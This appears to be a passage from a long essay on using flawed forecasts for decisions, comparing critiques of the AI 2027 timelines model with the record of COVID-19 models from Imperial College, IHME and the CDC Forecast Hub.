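In an early use of the method, Lempert and David Robalino compared four climate policies: doing nothing, taxing carbon, subsidising clean technology, and combining the tax with the subsidy. Their model had thirty uncertain inputs. They assembled 1,611 versions of the future. All of them reproduced economic history from 1950 to 2000, but their emissions by the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten.

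In these runs, the tax alone and the combination consistently beat the other two policies. The tax alone did best when climate damage was small and new technologies spread easily, and the combination did best otherwise. When the tax did best, the combination was usually only slightly worse. The researchers then had a computer search for futures that would overturn this conclusion, and it found none.

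They could recommend a policy without deciding which of the 1,611 futures was most likely. This is attractive to anyone looking at titotal's six curves, which also roughly fit the past and then diverge. But all 1,611 futures came from the same model, so running it more times wouldn't have helped if its structure left out something important.

Signposts may also be less useful for AI. The subsidy in the climate study ended once the new technology had clearly succeeded or failed. Someone starting a career could take a two-year job and then use METR's latest time horizons to decide what to do next. But it's hard to tell a steady curve from an accelerating one early on, and METR's measurements become unreliable for the most capable systems. The person may have little time left to act once the signpost is clear.

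### Do robust plans exist for AI?

titotal ended his critique with advice along these lines. He recommended plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty about AI and warned against actions that could "blow up in your face" if they turn out to be based on a bad mistake. So although he offered no forecast, he did offer an alternative way to decide.

*The practical value of flawed models* replies that in AI governance such plans may not exist, or may not be good in any future. What politicians will accept in the next two to five years is radically different from what they might accept over several decades, so work that suits one period may be wasted in the other. The essay also argues that inaction is a bet, because someone who stays in their job also relies on a model, even if it is unwritten.

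Made-up numbers for the earlier career example can illustrate the disagreement. The path planned around early AGI was worth 10 if AGI came early and 2 if it came late, and the slower path was worth 1 and 8. A compromise might be worth 4 in both cases. Someone who wants to be safe whatever happens would choose it, because the other paths could turn out to be worth only 2 or 1. But whatever the probability of early AGI, at least one of those paths is worth more than 4 on average. The better of the two is worth least when that probability is 40%, and even then both average 5.2.

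If the compromise is worth 6 in both cases, it is the best choice on average whenever the probability of early AGI is between about 29% and 50%. Someone whose estimate falls in that range doesn't need a precise forecast. The dispute over robust plans therefore depends partly on how much of what a person learns in a job aimed at one future would be useful in the other, and neither titotal nor the essay offers much evidence on this. The essay's contrast between state politics and a federal institution is plausible, but skills such as drafting legislation or testing AI systems would probably be useful in either future.

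The example also shows that "robust" can mean different things. One rule is to choose the plan with the best worst case. Another is to choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is how much worse a plan turns out than the best plan for the future that actually happens. When the compromise is worth 4, it is the choice under the first rule, but under the second it ties with the path planned around early AGI, since both have a largest regret of 6. Lempert and his colleagues say no such rule is best in every situation.

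The essay is more persuasive about people outside AI policy. It argues that most of them are doing almost nothing about AI, so titotal was warning the few who might be doing too much. The essayist looked for life decisions that people had based on AI 2027 and found examples such as saving less for a few years and delaying having children. The essay calls these reasonable hedges that would do no irreversible damage if AGI came late. That seems right for a 25-year-old who saves a little less, but it's much less clear for a 38-year-old who puts off having a child, because waiting a few years may mean never having one.

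Eli Lifland, replying under the critique, agreed with some exceptions that people shouldn't do things that will go badly wrong if AGI takes a long time. But he thought it was hard to follow the advice to be robust without at least a vague idea of how likely different possibilities are. He also pointed out that titotal hadn't said how likely he thought AGI was by 2030.

Lifland is right that some rough probabilities are hard to avoid. A plan can't be robust to everything, so someone has to decide which futures are plausible enough to include. A rule that favours plans that do well in most futures also depends on how many futures of each kind the analyst includes. If AGI arrives late in 900 of 1,000 simulated futures, the rule will tend to favour plans for late AGI, just as if the analyst had assumed a 90% chance of it.

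Still, people can make the decision with much rougher probabilities than a timelines model suggests. Lempert's method brings in probabilities only near the end. The climate study worked out which policy was better for each combination of probabilities, and readers could then check which policy their own probabilities favored. A person choosing between the two careers can do the same with the 40% threshold. If they think the probability of early AGI is between 5% and 25%, they already know which path to take, and a more precise estimate within that range won't help them choose.

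### A wide set of models

Gregory Lewis, another commenter on the critique, thought it implied a middle course for people who insist on forecasting with models. They should build a wide set of models, including some in which progress slows or stalls, and give AI 2027's very little weight in important decisions. He thought the right way to decide under severe uncertainty was still an open question.

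Suppose again that protection costs 1 and prevents a loss of 4, that one model gives a probability of 60%, and that the others average 10%. If we give the first model a tenth of the weight, the combined probability is 15%, which is below the 25% threshold, so we don't buy protection. If the true probability is 10%, Lewis's approach has helped us avoid the harm of relying on the first model alone. That model would change our decision only if we gave it more than 30% of the weight.

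But if the unusual model is right and the true probability is 60%, giving it a low weight means we pass up protection that would have gained us 1.4 on average. Lewis's approach limits the harm from relying on a bad model, but also limits how much we can learn from a good one. This is sensible when we can't tell which model is good, and combined forecasts did well in the COVID-19 pandemic. It makes less sense if someone has a strong argument for one model's structure.

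A set of models can also be less varied than it looks. titotal noted that most of his six curves put superhuman coders within ten years because they share the assumptions that current trends will continue, that superhuman coding is achievable soon, and that METR's time horizons are a reasonable measure of progress. If the last assumption is wrong, all six are wrong. To follow Lewis's advice properly, a forecaster would need models that don't use METR's data, such as models based on computing power or on how slowly companies adopt new technology.

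### Which AI decisions can tolerate a poor forecast

A poor forecast can be good enough for a decision if the same choice is best for every date that people seriously propose. Governments can pay for regular measurements of what AI systems can do, or plan how to respond to a serious AI incident. Both cost little compared with the harm they might reduce, and they would be useful whether AGI came in three years or thirty. The faults in the AI 2027 model hardly affect the case for either. They also hardly affect the case for a student taking a course on AI policy, or for a worker keeping somewhat more in savings in case their job disappears.

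Decisions about timing are much more sensitive to the forecast. If a foundation plans to spend its whole endowment before 2028, it will have nothing left for the following decade, which could be the one that matters. If it spreads the money over thirty years, most of it may arrive too late. Similarly, campaigners who persuade politicians to pass an emergency law may not be able to persuade them again if the emergency doesn't come. *The practical value of flawed models* accepts that in governance, overreacting to short timelines may do more harm than underreacting, partly because people who raise a false alarm lose credibility. For choices like these, corrections as large as those to the AI 2027 model can change which option is best.

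Most career choices fall in between. Taking a first job that you can leave after two years doesn't require a good forecast. Dropping out of university requires a somewhat better one, although the essay is probably right that a talented computer science student who leaves to work on AI safety will be fine. Spending your retirement savings on the assumption that money will soon be worthless requires a far better forecast than any that exists.

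Some decisions meant to prevent a catastrophe could cause another one. Arepo, a commenter on the critique, thought AI 2027 was reasonable if it only meant that people shouldn't dismiss an early date, but worried that others would use it to justify damaging relations between the United States and China. Arepo thought a war between great powers was more likely in the next decade than an AI takeover. The cost-loss rule assumes that protection has a known cost, which is smaller than the loss it prevents. A government that races a rival because of a forecast can't assume that, since the race might start a war or lead developers to neglect safety. Someone proposing a race would need much better evidence about the date than the AI 2027 model provided, and good evidence that racing would make anyone safer.

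## What the COVID-19 models got wrong, and what their critics got wrong

In March 2020 the British and American governments had to decide within days whether to close schools and keep people at home. They knew little more than roughly how fast the virus had spread in Wuhan and how many patients there had died. Two models built quickly from such data influenced them, one from Imperial College London and one from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington. Both soon had severe critics, most of whom offered no model of their own. We now know roughly how many people died, so we can ask whether governments would have done better without these models, and how accurate the critics were when they gave numbers.

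### Three policies and their death tolls

On 16 March Neil Ferguson's group at Imperial published *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions*, better known as Report 9. According to *Models for COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), the group adapted a simulation it had first developed in 2005 and used to plan for pandemic influenza.

The program uses census data to sort an artificial population into households, then assigns people to schools and workplaces. About a third of simulated infections happen at home, a third at school or work, and a third in the wider community. The modellers assumed that each case would at first infect 2.4 other people (a number called R0), with an average of 6.5 days between one infection and the next. They also assumed that 0.9% of infected people would die, 4.4% would need hospital treatment, and 30% of those in hospital would need critical care. They then chose a starting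 rate of infection that reproduced the deaths recorded by 14 March, and ran the simulation under different policies.

| Policy | Deaths in Great Britain | Deaths in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| No action, and nobody changes their behaviour | 510,000 | 2.2 million |
| Mitigation: isolate cases, quarantine their households, and keep over-70s away from others | About 250,000 | 1.1 to 1.2 million |
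| Suppression: isolation, quarantine, distancing for everyone, and closed schools and universities | 8,700 to 39,000 over two years | No figure given |

The suppression range depends on how many critical-care cases trigger the strictest measures. The report recommended suppression, mainly because even the best mitigation policy would need at least eight times as many hospital beds as Britain could provide in an emergency. It warned that distancing might be needed for two-thirds of the time until a vaccine arrived, perhaps 18 months later.

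The fatality rate was one of the most disputed inputs. John Ioannidis, one of the best-known critics of the forecasts, used a figure of 0.3% that month. At that rate, the projected deaths in Britain with no action fall from 510,000 to 170,000. If the need for beds falls in proportion, mitigation still requires almost three times the number available. A minister could therefore have rejected the forecast of 510,000 deaths and still accepted the argument against mitigation. The Imperial team had run a similar check and found that the relative effectiveness of the policies barely changed for fatality rates between 0.25% and 1%.

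By January 2022 the United Kingdom had recorded more than 150,000 deaths, well below the mitigation figure but above the report's highest suppression total of 120,000. The comparison is rough, because the government tightened and relaxed its rules on its own schedule, and the simulation left out vaccines and new variants. But if British policy counts as suppression, the report was too optimistic about it, though most of its critics had called it too pessimistic.

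Officials had also seen similar figures from elsewhere, so Britain would probably have had an alarming estimate in March even without Ferguson's program. An account published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) describes a paper of 7 March that put deaths in an unmitigated epidemic at 531,000. Another UK study, summarised in the Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 cases, deaths, and demand*, later gave 350,000.

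### The quarrel over the code

Ferguson said the program was "all in my head, completely undocumented". *Enhancing Covid-19 Decision-Making by Creating an Assurance Case for Simulation Models* (2020) calls this defensible for a team under such time pressure, but argues that builders should test a simulation more rigorously the more a decision depends on it. They should also have to show that both a model built for influenza and its original parameters suit a new disease.

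When Imperial released a tidied version of the code that spring, software engineers complained that the same inputs and random seed could produce different results. Some wanted the government to disregard the work. A coding error counts against a model even when there is no rival, as it did with AI 2027, but someone still has to check whether the error changed the answer. The simulation is random by design, and its users average over many runs, so an unrepeatable difference matters only if it is larger than the usual variation between runs. In June 2020 Stephen Eglen, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, ran the released code and got results close to those in Report 9.

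We can also check the main number without any code. If everyone mixes at random, the fraction z of people who are eventually infected satisfies

z = 1 − e^(−R0 × z)

When R0 is 2.4, the textbook equation predicts that 88% of people get infected. Britain had about 65 million people, so if 0.9% of those infected died, there would be about 515,000 deaths. That is close to the simulation's 510,000, partly by luck, since the simulation had only 81% of people infected. Still, a programming mistake can't have turned a true answer of 50,000 into 510,000, because the equation gives about the same total from the same inputs.

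The inputs were a more serious problem than the programming. In a 2021 paper, Wouter Edeling and colleagues tested the inputs to CovidSim, as the released program was called. Of its 940 parameters, 19 had most of the influence on the results, and three of these accounted for about two-thirds of the variation. The program could magnify uncertainty in the inputs by up to 300%, and its output poorly matched the deaths Britain recorded.

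In Report 9, raising R0 from 2.0 to 2.6 increases the projected deaths under no action by about a third, from 410,000 to 550,000, but more than doubles them under the strictest suppression policy, from 5,600 to 12,000. So the disputed projection of deaths under no action was one of the less sensitive ones, and the exact suppression figures were much less reliable.

### A curve that had to come down

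IHME released its first forecast ten days after Report 9. *Descriptive understanding and prediction in COVID-19 modelling* explains why IHME's scientists avoided simulating transmission. Most transmission models predicted that nearly everyone would catch the virus unless governments acted, and IHME thought these models couldn't account for how people and governments would respond. Deaths were also easier to count than infections when tests were scarce. IHME therefore fitted a curve to the deaths reported so far and extended it.

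The main curve, as IHME's team explained in an article for the International Institute of Forecasters, was the cumulative normal distribution. This means that daily deaths follow a bell curve. If deaths peak at d_peak on day t_peak, the number on day t is

d(t) = d_peak × e^(−(t − t_peak)² / 2σ²)

where σ measures the curve's width. The curve is symmetrical, so deaths must fall as fast as they rose. The daily percentage fall also gets larger every day after the peak. A forecaster who has data only from the rise has therefore already fixed the decline, without having observed any of it.

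IHME's first forecast had American deaths peaking at 2,271 a day on 15 April, as Nautilus' *Be Wary of a Model That Shows a Decline in COVID-19 Deaths* (2020) reported, and reaching 81,114 over four months. IHME added up separate curves for the states, but a single bell curve with the same peak and total has a standard deviation (σ) of about 14 days. The table compares this curve with an epidemic that distancing only just brings under control, where each case infects 0.9 others and deaths fall by 10% every 6.5 days.

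| Days after the peak | Bell curve | Each case infects 0.9 others |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,271 | 2,271 |
| 15 | 1,305 | 1,781 |
| 30 | 248 | 1,396 |
| 45 | 16 | 1,095 |

About 1,000 Americans a day were still dying of COVID-19 at the end of May, 45 days after the forecast peak. The country passed 150,000 deaths before the end of July, almost twice IHME's central estimate. That total was still inside the 95% range of 38,242 to 162,106 that KQED reported, but only because the range was so wide.

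IHME's *Forecasting COVID-19 impact on hospital bed-days, ICU-days, ventilator days and deaths* (2020) made its forecast on the condition that every state without distancing measures would adopt them within a week, and that all states would keep them for as long as the epidemic lasted. Many states didn't do so, which explains some of the error, but not why the forecast had deaths almost vanishing within weeks of the peak. Even states that kept strict measures could have had a slow decline like the one in the last column.

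Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell (2020) made this criticism in *Caution Warranted* in mid-April, while the model was still in use. They described the model as statistical, with no epidemiological basis. The most complete death curve available for fitting it came from Hubei, the Chinese province that includes Wuhan, where the government had imposed much stricter rules than any American state. The model assumed that distancing would work equally well everywhere. Its forecast for New York had jumped from 10,243 deaths to 15,546 in three days. People were also reading the top of its range as a worst case, even though the model implied that fewer than 5% of the population would catch the virus.

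Jewell and her co-authors offered no alternative forecast. They recommended that policymakers look at several models and rely on IHME's for the short term at most. They also agreed with its broad conclusions that hospitals might run out of beds and that states needed stronger measures. They judged the model by its use, accepting its forecast as support for preparing hospitals but not for deciding when to reopen.

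IHME extended the model's curve so that the decline in deaths could differ from the rise. *The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic* recounts that IHME then, in May, combined the death curves with a transmission model of the sort it had first rejected, and later replaced the curves with more flexible ones.

### Ranges that missed the next day's deaths

Marchant, Samia and colleagues (2020), in *Learning as We Go*, compared IHME's 95% prediction intervals for the next day's deaths in each state with the deaths reported. From 30 March to 2 April, the outcome fell outside the interval in 73%, 67%, 76% and 51% of states, when it should have done so in about 5%. Most of the misses were states with fewer deaths than forecast on the first day, but states with more on the second.

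Lockdowns, or the lack of them, don't explain these misses. People who die tomorrow usually caught the virus weeks ago, so no policy announced today could change tomorrow's death count. Reporting problems are a better excuse, because states reported deaths late and in batches, and one widely used data series showed a negative number of deaths in New York on 19 April because of a correction. But forecasters who know their data are this noisy should publish wider ranges.

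IHME widened its prediction intervals in early April. Between 74% and 100% of states then had next-day deaths inside the interval, but the central estimates were no more accurate. After a major revision at the start of May, the intervals narrowed and the share of states dropped to 45%. *A Case Study in Model Failure?* (Chin, Samia and colleagues, 2020) found the same pattern in New York. In late March, 45.7% of outcomes fell outside the intervals for forecasts up to two weeks ahead. In April, the intervals often covered something like 300 to 2,000 deaths a day, which was so wide that they were of little use for planning.

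Chin and colleagues also tested three other models for New York. Across all four, only about one forecast in ten came within 10% of the number of deaths in the data that model's builders had used. The Los Alamos National Laboratory model had the best-calibrated intervals, but its forecasts began on 16 April, after the main decisions, so Whitty's point about papers that arrive too late applies to it.

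Early forecasts didn't have to be overconfident, though. *Curating a COVID-19 data repository and forecasting county-level death counts* (2020) describes a set of forecasts for American counties. Between 11 April and 10 May, the 95% intervals for a week ahead contained the outcome about 95.6% of the time. This was an easier task, because many counties had few deaths or none and the forecasts looked only a week or two ahead, but the forecasters had at least limited themselves to claims their data could support.

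The forecasts of hospital demand may have mattered more than the forecasts of deaths. Between 25 and 31 March, IHME's intervals for the number of intensive-care beds New York would need on 1 April were 5,000 to 15,000 beds wide, yet all of them lay above the actual number. In late April the model's forecast was too low, predicting that New York would need no intensive-care beds by mid-May.

Chin and colleagues link inflated forecasts of this kind to a disaster in New York's nursing homes. On 25 March the state told the homes to take COVID-19 patients from hospitals, because officials expected hospitals to run out of beds. Hospitals sent them more than 4,500 patients, and over 5,800 people died of the disease in the state's nursing homes. IHME's model is very unlikely to have caused the order, since its first forecast came out at about the same time and the state was already relying on other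 projections that it might need 140,000 hospital beds. On 10 April, New York had 18,569 COVID-19 patients in hospital. We don't know how many of the nursing-home deaths the order caused, but this is a plausible case of a bad forecast doing more harm than no forecast would have.

Marchant and colleagues treated IHME's model as a black box and said they were not suggesting any changes to it. Their criticism is no weaker for that, and it required little more than IHME's published forecasts and a count of deaths. Chin and colleagues wanted models to pass tests like these, with the rules fixed in advance, before officials see the results. There was no time for a long trial in late March, but four days of next-day forecasts were enough to show that IHME's intervals were far too narrow.

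### Ioannidis and Taleb

Ioannidis and Nassim Taleb both argued in June 2020 that forecasting had failed, but for reasons that lead to very different policies.

Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020), in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, list about a dozen causes of failure, including poor data, secret methods, coding errors, and modellers who adjust their inputs until the results match what those around them expect. They give examples of forecasts that were far too high. One model estimated that Tennessee would need 15,500 hospital beds at its peak, and a few days later the estimate was 1,232. Another predicted more than 23,000 deaths within a month of Georgia's reopening, but 896 people died. They also complain that models covered only COVID-19 and left out the effects of lockdowns on cancer treatment, mental health and employment.

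Some of their other examples are weaker. They cite a forecast that swine flu would kill between 3,100 and 65,000 people in Britain, which did fail, because the actual toll of 457 was far below even the bottom of the range. But they also cite a forecast of 50 to 150,000 deaths, while accepting that the eventual number was close to the bottom of that range. A forecast whose range contains the outcome hasn't failed just because the top of the range is frightening. They also say this second forecast was about foot-and-mouth disease and led to the slaughter of millions of animals, but the paper they cite is about BSE, or mad cow disease, in sheep.

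Taleb objected to forecasters producing single numbers at all. He thought they "would have been wrong even if they got the prediction right". Deaths in epidemics have a fat tail, meaning that extreme outcomes are rare but not nearly as rare as a bell curve implies. In a simple version, the chance that an epidemic kills more than x people is proportional to x^(−α). If α is one half, an epidemic that kills a hundred times as many people is only ten times as rare. Each hundredfold step up in size then adds ten times as much to the average as the step before, so the average depends almost entirely on the largest epidemics, which we have hardly ever observed. A forecast of the average outcome therefore gives a government very little information. Taleb thought governments should plan for epidemics the way Dutch engineers build dykes, which have to hold back the highest flood rather than the average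 one.

Taleb and Pasquale Cirillo had based this on 72 major epidemics in history. Ioannidis and colleagues replied that a list of famous epidemics leaves out tens of millions of outbreaks that killed almost nobody. They are right that the omission makes a new outbreak look more dangerous than it is. But by mid-March 2020 the virus had already killed thousands of people, so outbreaks that killed two or three were no longer a sensible comparison. They make a stronger point when they guess, without giving a count, that thousands of forgotten outbreaks killed more than 1,000 people each. If so, even an outbreak of that size rarely becomes a catastrophe.

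The two sides disagree more about what governments should have done in June than in March. Ioannidis and colleagues accept that "better-safe-than-sorry responses are legitimate" until scientists know how lethal a new disease is and whom it threatens. They think governments should drop the extreme forecasts after that. Taleb's argument is persuasive for quick measures that do limited harm, since nobody needs a death forecast to justify those. But it doesn't help governments decide when to stop, or what to do if the precaution could itself cause a disaster. A government deciding in June whether to keep schools closed for another six months needed estimates of the benefits and harms of closure.

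The statistician Andrew Gelman sided mostly with Taleb in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*. He thought that point forecasts were close to useless and that forecasts with honest probabilities were very hard to make but still had to be attempted. He considered it unfair to treat IHME's failures as typical of serious epidemic models, and defended Imperial's later work as imperfect but transparent, noting that he had collaborated with one of its authors. One of his readers made the fair objection to Taleb that the influential forecasts of early 2020 were not single numbers. Report 9 gave tables of scenarios and IHME gave ranges, and Taleb didn't name any group that had done what he described.

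### The critic's own numbers

Ioannidis had published estimates himself. In a March 2020 article for the medical news site STAT, he supposed that 1% of Americans would catch the virus and that 0.3% of those infected would die, which gave about 10,000 deaths. On 9 April he made what he called an informed estimate, based on limited testing data, of fewer than 40,000 US deaths that season.

The country passed 40,000 deaths ten days later. On the day of his estimate, it had recorded more than 16,000 deaths and was adding nearly 2,000 a day, so daily deaths had to start falling almost at once to keep the total below 40,000. When *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* appeared in June, the count was above 110,000. By 2022 it was over a million, according to *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA*. His estimate was also close to the very bottom of the range that IHME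 had published two weeks before, and IHME's model, which he and his co-authors cited as a failure, had done considerably better than he had.

Gelman thought the April estimate was reasonable to make, since Ioannidis had mentioned the limits of the data and people learn a lot in two months. But he objected that an article about failed forecasts left the estimate out, and he thought Ioannidis should at least have asked which of his own assumptions had misled him. Gelman added that many of the faults the article listed also applied to a Stanford antibody study that Ioannidis had co-authored and, as far as Gelman knew, still stood by.

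The 10,000 figure is harder to judge. Some of Gelman's readers called it a terrible prediction, while another thought Ioannidis had only meant to show how much the answer depended on the assumptions. The second reading seems right, because he presented the figure as conditional. Imperial's 510,000 was also conditional, since it described what would happen if nobody acted, and anyone who excuses it for that reason has to excuse Ioannidis's figure too.

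But Imperial's condition was a policy, so ministers could choose whether to make it true, whereas nobody could directly choose Ioannidis's condition that only 1% of people would be infected. A forecast needed to establish how many people would be infected, and with an R0 of 2.4 the simulation gave 81% when nobody acted. His assumed fatality rate of 0.3% was also too low. A million deaths is about 0.3% of all Americans, so at that rate virtually every American would have had to catch the virus by 2022 to produce that many deaths.

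This doesn't undermine Ioannidis's criticisms of IHME's intervals or the Georgia forecast, which anyone can check by comparing the forecasts with outcomes. But it does make it hard to accept that governments would have been better off listening to him than to the models in March and April. Both figures were too low, but a government that planned for 40,000 deaths would have been less prepared than one that planned for IHME's 81,000.

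### When the deaths don't happen

Report 9's projection of 510,000 deaths was conditional on the "(unlikely) absence of any control measures or spontaneous changes" in behaviour. Britain then closed its schools and told people to stay at home, so the actual death toll can't directly confirm or refute the projection. One of Gelman's readers compared the critics to someone who wears a seat belt on a doctor's advice, doesn't crash, and decides the advice was worthless.

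The same confusion made Ferguson appear to change his mind. About a week after Report 9, he told a parliamentary committee that he was "reasonably confident" British hospitals would cope, and that demand for intensive care would peak by mid-April, as Reason reported. The outlook had changed mostly because Britain had by then introduced the strict measures that his report had recommended.

Public health researchers share some of the blame with readers. Vikram Patel of Harvard complained that early models had caused panic with "mountains of dead bodies" and that modellers hadn't admitted their huge assumptions. *Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic* replies that modellers stated their assumptions for most good models, but concedes that they could have said plainly that the worst case would never occur. They could reasonably have said so, because people who see hospitals filling up stay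 at home whether or not anyone orders them to.

NIHR Imperial BRC's *Non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (2020) reports that Imperial researchers later estimated that lockdowns and similar measures had saved 3.1 million lives in 11 European countries by early May 2020, including 470,000 in Britain. But that estimate rests on a model's figure of 3.2 million deaths without the measures, which nobody could observe. If the model left out people's own caution, frightened citizens would have saved some of those lives anyway. The estimate therefore can't serve as independent evidence that the March projections were right.

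*Tracking COVID-19 models can feel like a brutal roller coaster*, from the Center for Health Journalism, points out that staying at home changes an epidemic, whereas carrying an umbrella doesn't make rain less likely. This makes warnings hard to score. Suppose one expert puts the chance of disaster at 50% if people ignore the danger and 5% if they act, while another puts it at 5% either way. If people act and there is no disaster, the result doesn't show which expert was right, because both gave it a 95% chance. If people ignore the danger and there is still no disaster, the evidence favours the second expert by 1.9 to 1.

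A modeller could abuse this by claiming that the warning prevented every disaster that didn't happen. But we can sometimes check whether the stated condition held. Georgia did reopen, and it had a small fraction of the deaths forecast for a reopening. The most likely excuse is that people there stayed cautious on their own, but a model of reopening should have included that. We can score IHME's next-day forecasts because nobody had time to respond to them. Scientists can also test parts of a projection separately, as they did when antibody surveys gave them better estimates of the fatality rate.

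### Warnings about AI

The simulations behind AI 2027 are conditional projections too, because they left out events such as government intervention. If governments had halted the training of new systems in 2026 and no superhuman coder appeared in 2027, that would tell us little about whether the simulated dates were right. But Lifland and Jurkovic adjusted their final forecasts to allow for such events, so the coder's absence would still count against those forecasts. Carlsmith's 10% also has to account for whatever people do to prevent a catastrophe, because it is his probability that one will happen by 2070.

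Anyone who defends a missed date by saying that people heeded the warning should be able to say what those people did and estimate how many months it delayed the predicted outcome. This defense will rarely work for short-range forecasts. The systems that METR will measure in three months are mostly in training or already finished, so forecasting their time horizons is a little like forecasting tomorrow's COVID-19 deaths. If such a forecast misses badly, the most likely explanation is that the forecasting model is wrong.

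*We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares forecasts about COVID-19 with forecasts about AI. The essayist had greatly overestimated the difference between countries with and without lockdowns, having failed to foresee how much people would protect themselves once hospitals filled up. The essayist then made a similar mistake about AI, not expecting ChatGPT to make the public and politicians take the risks more seriously. Both forecasts got the narrow trend about right but left out how people would react to it. A reader of the essay calls this "sleepwalk bias", which means imagining that people will walk into a disaster without noticing it.

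If the essayist is right, many forecasts of AI catastrophe are somewhat too high for the same reason that the 510,000 figure was. The essay suggests writing detailed scenarios as a remedy, because it is hard to describe a city full of dying people and crowded restaurants without noticing that something is wrong. AI 2027 is such a scenario, and it does describe what governments and companies would do each month.

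The comparison with COVID-19 fails in one respect, because people may react to AI forecasts in ways that increase the risk. Almost everyone who believed Report 9 had a reason to avoid infection, so belief in the forecast reduced deaths. A forecast that AGI is two years away may persuade a government to regulate, but it may also persuade investors to pay for more chips or a rival country to hurry. The warning could then help bring AGI sooner, which would make the forecaster look more accurate.

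## Whether an alternative forecast is ever missing

Someone who gives up the least bad model can almost always replace it with a baseline forecast, a deliberately simple one such as "no change" or "the trend continues". In April 2020, for example, anyone could have forecast COVID-19 deaths by assuming that next week would look like last week. People who defend the least bad model often assume that there is no replacement.

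A baseline gives more elaborate models something to beat, even if nobody believes it is a good forecast. If a model can't beat it, the baseline is the least bad forecast available, and a critic can show this without a theory of epidemics or AI.

### Scoring a range

Forecasters usually give ranges, so a fair comparison needs a score that rewards narrow ranges but punishes misses. The interval score does both. For a range from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α,

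score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome falls outside the range)

A lower score is better. For an 80% range, α is 0.2, so each unit by which the range misses the outcome adds 10 to the score. Suppose three forecasters give 80% ranges for next week's deaths, and 100 people die.

| Forecast | Range | Width | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 60 to 140 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
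| Baseline | 50 to 150 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Confident model | 80 to 90 | 10 | 100 | 110 |

The confident model missed by only 10 deaths, but it scores worse than the baseline because its forecast was so much more certain. If 85 people had died, it would have scored 10 and easily beaten the baseline, so a single outcome can't show which forecaster is better.

Forecasters can't expect to improve their score by giving a range they don't believe. Raising the top of an 80% range by one death always adds 1 to the width, and reduces the penalty by 10 if the outcome is above the range. This is worth doing while the chance of such an outcome is more than 10%. The best range therefore leaves a 10% chance that the outcome is above it and, by the same reasoning, a 10% chance that it is below, which makes it an honest 80% range.

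### The same deaths as last week

In April 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Every week, universities, companies and a few individuals sent it forecasts of deaths in each state for the next one to four weeks. Each forecast gave 23 points on a probability distribution, which were the median and the ends of 11 ranges. The Hub's main measure was the weighted interval score, which combines the scores for all the ranges with the error of the median (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021, *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*).

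*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 sets of forecasts over 79 weeks, including the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's own baseline. The baseline used the latest week's number of deaths as its median for every future week and based its ranges on the size of past weekly changes, without using any epidemiology.

Of the other 27 models, 18 beat the baseline, three of them by only 1% or 2%. The worst of the remaining 9 had more than three times the baseline's error. Many of these 9 came from capable teams with detailed data. Someone who relied on one of them because it was the only model they knew would have done better by copying last week's number.

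The results also include a later model from IHME, whose early forecasts had poor ranges. The later model's 95% ranges still contained the outcome only 59% of the time, but its error was 21% lower than the baseline's. Officials therefore had good reason to prefer it to assuming no change, even though critics could rightly call its stated confidence far too high.

The Hub's ensemble, which combined all the eligible forecasts each week, had the best overall score. At first it averaged them at each of the 23 points, and from late July 2020 it took the median. It had 39% less error than the baseline and was the only model to beat the baseline in every location. It made the single best forecast less often than any other model, but it was the only one to rank in the top half more than 75% of the time. Some models' forecasts were too high and others too low, so combining them cancelled part of the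 error.

The best individual model did almost as well, with 37% less error than the baseline. The ensemble's main advantage was that nobody had to know in advance which model would be best. More complicated ways of combining the forecasts were modestly more accurate on average but less consistent.

Errors grew quickly as teams forecast further ahead. Four-week forecasts had about 76% more error than one-week forecasts. Two teams forecast up to 20 weeks ahead for every state, and their error at 20 weeks was 2.9 to 4 times their error at one week. But the baseline's average error also nearly doubled between one week and four, and 19 models beat it at four weeks, compared with 11 at one week. A model can therefore become more useful even as it becomes less accurate, because its usefulness depends on how well people could forecast without it.

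A forecast can beat the baseline and still not be good enough for a particular decision. In *When are predictions useful?*, Marshall, Parker and Gardner (2024) propose a version of the interval score with an added threshold that depends on how people will use the forecast.

### When cases rose quickly

Forecasts of new cases did much worse than forecasts of deaths. People usually test positive well before they die, so forecasters could use recent case counts to predict deaths. Ordinary public-health data contained no similar early signal for cases.

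*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated about 9.7 million case forecasts made between July 2020 and December 2021. Only 7 of 22 teams beat the baseline for states, and 11 did for the country. The abstract describes most case forecasts as better than the baseline, which is hard to reconcile with these counts.

The forecasts were worst when cases were changing fast, when officials most needed them. As cases grew in the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of outcomes fell inside the 95% ranges. The baseline always predicts a flat line, so its central forecast was wrong then too. It still beat most teams while cases were rising or falling because its ranges were wider.

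The CDC stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021 after their ranges had failed in repeated surges. It had no better case forecast to post instead, but withdrawing the models was still reasonable. Lopez and colleagues recommend that officials use a broad set of indicators, including current counts of cases, hospital patients and deaths.

One team, which combined three machine-learning models and chose their weights by hand each week, did better than the Hub's ensemble on most measures. But it stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, before the Delta wave, so it missed some of the hardest months to forecast. Even with millions of forecasts to score, it's difficult to tell how much of its success came from its method.

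### Projections months ahead

The closest COVID-19 equivalents to an AI timelines model are the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub's projections, which looked 3 to 12 months ahead. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) describes 14 public rounds between February 2021 and November 2022. In most rounds, teams modelled four scenarios that combined two uncertain factors, such as high or low vaccine uptake and a more or less transmissible variant.

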